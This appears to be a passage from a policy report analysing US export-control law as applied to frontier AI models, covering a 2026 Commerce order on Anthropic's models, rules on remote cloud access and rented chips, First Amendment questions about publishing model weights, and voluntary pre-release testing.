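| Role of other agencies | No formal approval, according to Kessler | Defense and State must agree |
| Destinations | All countries | All except Canada |
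| Duration | Until another letter | One year, with possible extensions |

A published entry would have required BIS to describe the dangerous ability in general terms. OpenAI and Google could then have checked their own models against it, and Anthropic could have pointed to any competitor's model that met it. The time limit would have made BIS review the control after a year or let it lapse. The need for speed probably did not rule out this route, because the 2020 control took effect on the day BIS published it and BIS took comments afterward.

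A general control would have been harder to draft than a letter. BIS would have had to find a measurable line between a model that helps people fix software flaws and one that helps them attack, and the same model often does both. A classified threshold, like the one in the June 2 executive order, would not work well in a public list. A general control might also have taken several companies' products offline at once. The letter limited the damage to one company, which is an advantage if the government is acting on uncertain evidence.

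In June, BIS had a published control on model weights, entry 4E091, which it was not enforcing. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably exceeded the entry's compute threshold. But the entry would not have done what Lutnick wanted, because it did not cover remote use and it exempted American companies' permanent foreign staff.

### Whether other developers received letters

No other AI developer is publicly known to have received such a letter. BIS does not publish them, so another developer could have received one without the public knowing, though an order that took a popular model offline would be hard to hide. Rozenshtein noted in mid-June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. That fed suspicions that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon's designation of the company as a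 supply-chain risk.

At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and limited access to a small group of vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI announced the limited release on June 26, the day Lutnick sent Anthropic the list of approved Mythos users, and called it a short-term step.

OpenAI did not need a license and would not have broken export control law by refusing. But it had just seen Commerce take a competitor's models off the market with a letter. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler answered that developers had now seen the "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose makers skip the voluntary process.

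## Remote access to models and to computing power

A foreign customer can use American AI without importing anything, either by sending questions to a model that the developer hosts or by renting chips in a data center and running its own programs on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) long held that the first was not an export of the model and that the second was not an export of the chips. The government departed from the first position in its June 2026 order to Anthropic, and BIS worked around the second in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

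### Technology, software and release

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an item has to leave the country, or someone has to reveal it to a foreigner, before there is an export. Three definitions determine how this applies to a hosted model:

- *Technology* is information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain or repair an item. The production drawings for a chip are an example.
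- *Software* is one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out.
- A *release* happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either one in speech or writing.

Model weights fit the first two definitions badly. They are numbers that a separate program has to read, which counts against calling them software. BIS put them under technology in its former control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, although they do not much resemble a drawing or a manual. The classification matters inside the United States because the deemed export rule covers only technology and source code. Giving the weights to a French engineer in San Francisco is a deemed export if they are technology, but not if they are closer to a compiled program.

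Neither label turns an ordinary chat into an export of the model, because the user never receives the weights. An answer could itself be an export of technology, for example if a model gave someone in Tehran unpublished instructions for making a controlled machine part. But that would depend on the content of that answer, and it would not make the model's other answers exports.

### The cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

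BIS worked out its position in letters to companies that asked how the EAR applied to cloud computing. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity is a service rather than a shipment of an item, and the EAR do not generally regulate services. The provider still had to follow the rules for any controlled software it sent to users, and a user who uploaded controlled data to a foreign server was the exporter of that data.

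In its January 2011 opinion, BIS reasoned that the provider did not need deemed export licenses for foreign administrators who maintained its systems, because it was not the exporter of its customers' data. In November 2014, BIS again found no export when customers use software over the internet, as long as the customers did not receive the program itself.

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that, until November 2026, a data center could give customers remote access to hardware that it would have needed a license to ship to their countries.

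Each of these opinions answered one company's question, none amended the regulations, and BIS can change its position. They also predate AI models that can do a skilled person's work; in 2014, a foreign user of hosted engineering software still had to be an engineer. But cloud companies relied on the opinions for well over a decade, and BIS had not withdrawn them when it sent Anthropic its order.

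### Access as an export: the June 2026 reading

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a license before foreign nationals could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic did not give customers the weights of either model, so the requirement made sense only if access itself counted as an export, reexport, transfer or release. Commerce does not appear to have published an argument that it does.

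The best argument for controlling remote access is that it can defeat the purpose of export controls. A foreign intelligence officer who can direct Mythos to search a power company's software for flaws gets the benefit that worries the government, with or without a copy of the model. The EAR already treat handing over the password to encrypted technology like handing over the technology, and they could treat a login to a powerful model the same way. Remote access can also transfer part of the model's ability over time, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation.

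The password comparison is weaker than it looks, because a password lets the recipient read the technology, while a login only lets a customer use the model. Similarly, a laboratory in Ohio that tests samples for a foreign company sends back results without exporting its microscope. The risk that users will copy a model through its answers is a better reason for concern, but copying requires a large number of answers, and Lutnick's order applied from a foreign user's first question.

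BIS's actions also support the older reading. Its January 2025 license requirement for model weights did not cover remote use. In November 2026, five months after the Anthropic order, it restricted cloud computing by regulating the chips, without declaring access to be an export. Under the current wording of the law, the older reading is considerably stronger. The order did address a real danger, which is a reason for Congress to change the law.

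Whether Anthropic's foreign employees receive technology, in the export-control sense, depends on their jobs. An engineer who handles the weights may be receiving it, if weights count as technology, but an accountant who only types questions into the model receives no more than a customer does.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House bill, would settle whether the Commerce Department has authority over remote access by adding it to the activities the department can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

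The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service, to access an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The access must also be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

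A Canadian in Chicago who logs in to a server in Oregon would meet the first part of the definition, because the user does not have to be abroad. "Item" would cover chips as well as software and technology, so one statute could support controls on both rented computers and hosted models. The bill extends ECRA's penalties to people who provide or use unlawful access. It covers negligence, so a cloud company that never checked its customers could face civil penalties, but it leaves the standard of intent for criminal cases unchanged.

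Commerce would have to inform two congressional committees of planned regulations, including the risk each one addresses and its effect on the economy, but would not need their approval. The duty refers to regulations, so it would not obviously apply to a letter sent to one company.

The bill amends ten sections of ECRA but not section 4817, the provision on emerging technologies that Lutnick cited in June in the Anthropic dispute. Commerce could presumably use its new general power to restrict access to a model, but the special procedure for emerging technologies would still refer only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

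Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in April 2025. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes him as arguing that "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access, so China can "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill-tracking page. The House used a procedure for measures with broad support, which requires a two-thirds majority.

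The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick of Pennsylvania, introduced in December 2025 according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Neither bill has become law. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the proposal among upcoming legislation on December 4. If the Senate has not acted by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

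The House vote shows that many lawmakers thought the existing law fell short or was at least unclear. The vote is only modest evidence about ECRA's meaning, since Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has.

### Rented chips and the guidance of May 2025

A Chinese company needed a US license to receive advanced chips, even at a site in Norway or Malaysia, because the control depended on where the company was headquartered. But it could rent the same chips in the same building from somebody else without a license. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides this kind of service to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press. US officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China itself, which was always illegal.

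BIS first addressed rental on May 13, 2025, the day Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. One of the guidance documents it issued that day was a policy statement on the training of AI models for companies from Macau or Country Group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. It described three activities that might need a license:

- selling advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for such companies;
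- turning over chips already abroad for that purpose;
- helping with the training, if the helper is a US person.

In each case, the license requirement depended on knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement explained how existing end-use controls could apply to AI. It did not create a general ban on training models for Chinese companies.

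That condition was hard to apply because a general-purpose model has many possible uses and, during training, no users yet. A chip seller might know that a customer in Hangzhou was training a language model without knowing that a military intelligence service would later adopt it. The guidance probably deterred deals with obvious military links but had little effect on ordinary commercial rental.

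BIS added a narrower safeguard in January 2026, when it began reviewing license applications for some chip exports to China case by case. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) required recipients to screen their customers and prevent remote access by unauthorized parties. These requirements applied to chips shipped under those licenses, not to chips rented in other countries.

### Section 744.24

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. The section requires a license for chips that will give companies from Macau or D:5 countries more than 12 million aggregate TPP of remote computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed licenses to receive the chips. BIS will review license applications case by case and may grant them.

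The rule controls the shipment of the chips and later changes in their use, and renting them out is the use that triggers the license requirement. A data center that takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips needs a license because the change of use can count as an in-country transfer. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the rule covers remote access less directly, through its controls on the chips. BIS could therefore leave most of its cloud opinions in place.

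Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Morrison Foerster notes that the test applies to the exporter's knowledge at the time of the transaction. A seller that investigated properly and found no Chinese customers has not broken the rule if the data center signs one later. BIS expects "robust due diligence" from sellers and data centers, which includes tracing direct and indirect ownership, because a company in Dublin with a parent in Shanghai counts as Chinese.

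*Linked data centers.* The rule counts data centers together when a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between sites, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider using separate computers for customers from the listed places.

The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content does not apply to foreign-made servers that contain covered US-origin chips. If a Taiwanese company builds a server with these chips, US export controls apply to the server even if the chips account for less than 25 percent of its value.

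*Recommender systems.* The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as programs that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. The exclusion presumably matters to companies like ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, which runs recommender systems and trains language models. The same chips can do both, so a data center relying on the exclusion needs to know what its customer is using them for.

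The table applies these terms to a company with headquarters in Shanghai that rents Nvidia H100 chips, each with a TPP of 15,832.

| Arrangement | License needed under section 744.24? |
| --- | --- |
| 500 chips at one data center in Japan | No: 7.9 million TPP |
| 800 chips at the same data center | Yes: 12.7 million TPP |
| 500 chips at each of two linked data centers in Japan | Yes: 15.8 million TPP |
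| 800 chips in Japan, rented through an Irish subsidiary | Yes, because the ultimate parent is in China |
| 800 chips in Japan, used only to recommend products to shoppers | No |
| 800 chips in Virginia | Apparently not, because the chips stay in the United States |

The last row shows an odd gap. Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. BIS's unfinished 2024 proposal for US cloud providers would have addressed that case.

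BIS's explanation of the rule also leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined, because it refers to providing computing power to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in others. A data center that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese customers would exceed the limit only if it added them up, which a cautious operator would do.

The rule also covers "direct or indirect" access to computing power. A Chinese company that buys a huge number of answers from a model hosted in Japan uses computing power indirectly, even though it rents no chips. If BIS applied the limit to that company, it would be using a chip control to partly restrict access to hosted models, and it would not have to argue that using a model is an export. The rule's stated target is cloud computing, and BIS has not said that it reads the phrase that broadly.

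### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832. At 16 bits it is half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the result is nearly the same. The limit in chips is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

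At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s perform

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 operations would then take

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

Reaching 10^26 would take more than ten years. Using 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would halve the times. Newer chips would not change these times much, because their TPP is higher and fewer of them fit under the limit. About 333 of Nvidia's B200s, with a TPP of roughly 36,000 each, would reach the limit.

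A Chinese developer that stays below the capacity limit at one data center cannot train a leading model in a reasonable time, but it can still do useful work. Training DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 operations, would take about 39 days. Fine-tuning a large published model with 10^23 operations would take about four days. The limit applies to capacity at any moment, not total use over time, so a customer could run 750 chips continuously for years without exceeding it.

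Unlike the training thresholds, the limit also counts computing power used to run models. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, expects Chinese labs to move training back to China and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This may be partly because running models is much easier to split among small, unconnected sites than training them.

### Existing services and the five added countries

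A data center that was already providing Chinese companies with more than the limit has 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". The penalty is unusual because BIS threatens the operator's future shipments rather than simply calling the continued service a violation. BIS may have done this because, if the chips arrived lawfully and their use has not changed, there is no new export or transfer to license. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have separate, conditional relief for 30 days, which runs to December 21 according to AIAIAI.FYI.

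BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to justify the separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A friendly government that ignores evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system.

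The exemption for buyers with US headquarters depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, calls the exemption a carve-out for the big American cloud companies. An American operator in Malaysia can expand without a license, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But section 744.24 still applies, so the American company needs a license to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

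### Early objections

Some of the first complaints were about how the government made the rule. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment, citing ECRA. The agency's press release attributed the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The authorship does not make the rule invalid, but if BIS's own specialists were less involved in drafting it, that may help explain the questions it leaves open.

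The most serious legal objection concerns the status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements on this "significant but contestable." If BIS now regards some of those arrangements as violations, operators can answer that they relied on its published opinions from 2009 and 2014. That would be a good defense, at least where the May 2025 guidance had not warned them about a military or intelligence use. The firm also urges companies to comment on the size of the limit and the method of adding up linked sites. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services.

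The day after BIS released the text of the rule, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reported that Nvidia had warned customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of the delayed deals may go ahead once BIS starts deciding license applications, so the permanent loss could be smaller.

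Other critics think the government has not gone far enough. Senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review chip licenses for China and require Commerce to track chips after sale, the Associated Press reported. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is on the order of a million H100s, and a limit on rented chips in other countries does not affect them.

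## Published weights and the limits on licensing them

Controls on remote access depend on a company that can refuse customers. Once a developer posts a model's weights for download, users no longer need such a company and can remove the model's safeguards with further training, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). US export law mostly does not restrict published weights.

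### What counts as published

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. However capable the model is, a developer in Seattle can therefore post its weights online, and a user in Shanghai can download them, without a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Even a company on the Entity List can download the weights, because that list restricts only items subject to the EAR.

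"Open-weight" is a looser term than "published" in the EAR. A developer that approves applicants one by one, or forbids them to share the weights, probably has not published the weights. Licenses that allow copying but ban certain uses are harder to classify, though a ban on using the model to design weapons, for example, restricts use more than dissemination. The EAR's definition also does not require the owner's consent, so weights that a thief posts online may count as published.

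Section 734.7 keeps two kinds of material under control even after publication. One is certain encryption software, a control left over from a 1990s dispute. The other, added by BIS in 2020, is a file that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver. Model weights are in neither group, and BIS expressly left published weights out of its former entry 4E091. But BIS can narrow the exclusion for published material by regulation, as it did for gun files, and its reasoning there could extend to weights, which a machine can also use directly.

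### Control before release

Model weights are subject to the EAR until the developer posts them, so BIS could in principle send an is-informed letter to a company that has announced an open release. But posting the weights exports and publishes them simultaneously, and the EAR, which the letter relies on, does not cover published material.

BIS's older guidance favors the developer. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the agency considered the case of a researcher whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. It said the requirement made no difference under the EAR, although publishing without clearance might break other laws. Section 734.7 also protects some sharing before publication, such as sending algorithms or datasets to foreign co-authors, journal editors or conference organizers with the intention of publishing them. Sending an advance copy of the weights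 to a foreign hosting company does not seem to qualify, so a letter could probably cover that transfer even if it could not stop the public release.

To control the release itself, BIS would probably have to amend section 734.7 to list some class of weights alongside the encryption and gun files. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) would let it do this quickly, without public comment. If BIS relied on ECRA's section on emerging technologies, it would again face the exception for informational materials, which fits a file offered free to everyone better than paid access to a hosted model.

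The First Amendment is a larger obstacle. US courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a rule that requires official permission to publish. The main issue in the encryption cases was whether that suspicion extends to computer files.

### Bernstein and Junger

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The department told him to get a license first, as an arms exporter would. He sued in 1995, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech and that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint.

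President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996, but without the usual freedom to publish. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still stated that its guidance on published technology did not apply to encryption software transferred under that order. Bernstein continued his lawsuit against the new rules. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for him in *Bernstein v. United States* in May 1999. It found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licenses, with no firm deadline for a final decision and no court review.

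The panel did not decide whether compiled object code is speech. A few months later, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the case eventually ended without a new ruling on the main question. People still cite *Bernstein* for the idea that code is speech, but the appeals court's opinion is not binding precedent.

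*Junger v. Daley* did produce a binding but more modest opinion. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a license for the electronic version. A district judge upheld the license requirement because code is mainly functional rather than expressive. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

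The Sixth Circuit held that what code can do affects how far the government may regulate it. It called for "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the harm is real and that its rule would materially reduce it. The court did not strike down the license requirement, but sent the case back to the district judge because the rules had changed in the meantime.

That change, in January 2000, let people post encryption source code without a license if they told the Commerce Department where they had posted it. In 2021 BIS dropped the notice requirement for code that uses standard cryptography. The lawsuits were only one reason for the relaxation. Foreign competitors already offered strong encryption, so US companies were losing sales and the controls were doing less and less to keep it from foreign buyers.

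### Whether weights are speech

No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that it does. The article treats language models as a special case because they model expressive activity and are made from human expression. On that view they are "pure speech", and a law aimed at them would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the narrowest workable means. The comparison of source code to a musical score in *Junger* also supports protection, since researchers exchange weights to study and build on each other's work.

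*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) starts from a model's outputs. Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and the Supreme Court confirmed a right to editorial control in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Barthold compares a developer's choice of training data and guardrails to an editor's choices. The weights contain the results of those choices, so a ban on distributing them arguably suppresses the edited work. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), an earlier case on the right to receive information, the Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing for foreign communist propaganda, in that case a copy of the Chinese magazine *Peking Review*. A US ban on downloading Chinese weights would have to overcome that precedent.

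Rozenshtein (2024) argues the opposite in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. People use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Nobody reads billions of weights to learn what a developer thinks, and even specialists can interpret only parts of them. A rule on weights would still let the developer publish the training code and a paper about the model. In *Bernstein*'s terms, weights look more like object code than source code.

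Others think the protection is weaker. The law professor Peter Salib argues that a chatbot's answers are nobody's protected speech, because neither the developer nor the user has thought of or endorsed them. But the First Amendment still applies, less strictly, when the government regulates a tool that helps people speak or listen, such as a loudspeaker. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also accepts that a law on weights could be unconstitutional in some cases. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, but they still class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint.

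The case against treating weights as pure speech seems stronger, mainly because people communicate so little through the numbers themselves. A court that followed *Junger* would probably still apply intermediate scrutiny and ask whether the control would materially reduce the harm. The government would then have to explain what it gains by requiring licenses for American weights if comparable foreign ones can be downloaded.

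### Vagle's licensing proposal

It is unclear whether model weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for courts to decide. The system would then have a better chance of surviving if a court later ruled that weights are speech.

The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The Court held that the censor must either grant the license or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor must also prove that the film is unprotected, and the exhibitor is entitled to a prompt ruling from a judge.

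The June 2026 order to Anthropic had almost none of these features. A system that followed *Freedman* would turn this around. If a developer gave notice of an open release, BIS might have 30 days to go to court with evidence that the model was dangerous, and the developer could publish if BIS did nothing. (The 30 days are only an illustration.)

Officials would object that evidence about a model's cyber abilities may be classified, and that a judge would have to weigh it quickly even though the harm from a wrong decision could not be undone. They could also argue that the law does not require *Freedman*'s full protections here. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the full set for park permits, because the permit rules had nothing to do with what people said. A license that depended only on a model's ability to break into computers might be treated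 the same way, but the rules would still need clear standards and effective court review.

### Where export controls still work

Developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Starting from this fact, Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but "only at the right chokepoints".

The regulations described so far can apply both before and after a developer publishes a model's weights. Before release, BIS can restrict the chips the developer needs to train the model, and then the weights themselves while the developer still has the only copies. After release, BIS can still restrict some of the large-scale computing that foreign companies use to run the model. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, would come under the November 2026 limit if it rented enough advanced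 chips in Japan to serve its customers. BIS can also require licenses for some kinds of help. An American engineer who set up a published model for Russian military intelligence would need a license, because the EAR restrict certain support by US persons even when the item itself is outside the regulations.

Each of these has an obvious gap. The November limit would not apply to a Japanese cloud company that downloaded Kimi and sold access to it on its own chips, unless the company was supplying computing power to Chinese companies. No export control stops someone from running a small published model on a laptop, and US export controls do not stop an American from downloading Chinese weights.

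Licensing open weights would also require developers to check who their users were, which Just Security says would destroy "the core of open access" and do little about misuse at home. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested in August 2025 that the administration was against export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). In the summer of 2026, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that developers of open models should have the same duties to reduce risk as other developers.

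### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of a US control depends heavily on what people can already download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open model's score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

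Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until another open model comes out, so a single figure depends as much on release dates as on ability. Raschka found lags of about two to six months at release for several leading open models since 2024. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so one set of tests cannot measure the gap across several years.

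The gap in cybersecurity is somewhat wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry found in October that the best open model on Epoch's cyber index scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai; Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had not yet been released. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

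In December the institute tested Kimi against one of the two models in the June license order. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi and Mythos 5 did about equally well on three new "cyber ranges", simulated networks for testing attacks, although neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot released Kimi's weights 145 days after Commerce sent the order, so even if Commerce had kept the order in force and it had worked perfectly, foreigners could by then have downloaded a model with roughly the same skill at these tasks.

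### What this means for a control on American weights

A license requirement for American open weights would currently achieve very little. It would have held back Ergo while a model with a higher overall score was free to download from China. The 2025 rule exempted weaker closed models for the same reason. The main exception would be an American model that was worse overall but much better at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens, because a general index could miss that ability.

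The control could also do harm. Another Just Security article argues that most governments, universities and startups will build on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. If the United States shut down its open-weight developers, these users would turn to Chinese models. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government should instead make safer American open models a national priority.

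A US license requirement would matter more if China stopped publishing its best weights, because the requirement could then hold back abilities that nobody else was giving away. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. A license requirement would also matter more if an American company wanted to publish a model close to the best closed ones, which none has done recently.

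### What defenders can do with a delay

Supporters of controls can reply that a few months are worth having, because a company that gets a powerful model before attackers do can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a healthy mix of open and closed models so that such defensive tools spread widely. The writer Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, objects that defenders need the better model first, because if both sides get the same model at the same time, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. AISI likewise says the gap between closed and open models "gives advance notice" of what will soon be available without safeguards.

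Events in the fall of 2026 partly support this argument. Companies disclosed a wave of critical software flaws in October, and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a growing effort to patch them that has strained the people who respond to attacks. More time would help them, but only if the fixes reach users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, Epoch AI, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before the corrected software had reached the public. A software company that takes months to send out an update therefore loses much of the benefit of the extra time.

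Most of today's delay also arises because leading American companies keep their best weights private for commercial and safety reasons and developers of open models need time to catch up, rather than because of a license requirement for published weights. Limits on chips may slow Chinese developers further, though Raschka's and Epoch's figures cannot show by how much. Protecting private weights from theft and enforcing the chip controls look like more promising ways to lengthen the delay than licensing the weights that American companies choose to publish.

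## US rules outside export control: pre-release testing and state reporting laws

Export controls give officials little information about models that developers keep on American servers, and no federal law requires developers to tell the government that a powerful model exists. Federal agencies now learn about these models mainly through voluntary testing, which President Trump formalized in June 2026. California requires developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and New York will require the same from January 1, 2027.

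### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 on May 21. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) says he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, and calls the final order a scaled-back version. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to finish two tasks within 60 days.

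One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. A model above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no numeric threshold or public definition, and the Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with several other officials. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

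The other job was a voluntary framework, through which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends with the release to partners, not the public release. A developer that planned to give a model to a group of electric utilities on October 31 could give it to the government on October 1. The order doesn't set a period between the partner release and the public release, so the public might get the model a day or months later.

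Developers would give access to a model, but the order lists no records they must hand over with it. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants could still face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of safety tests. It also says the system could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short.

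Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as the basis for a license, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its AI framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It invited AI companies to review the document, SiliconANGLE reported in *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). A coalition letter of September 9, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged the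 president to release it. The framework was still secret on October 13, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of the details outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether a participating company may still share a model with foreign governments. Such sharing matters to Britain, for example, because its AI Security Institute tests American models before launch.

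There is no public list of participants either. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for publishing the results and did not include other leading developers.

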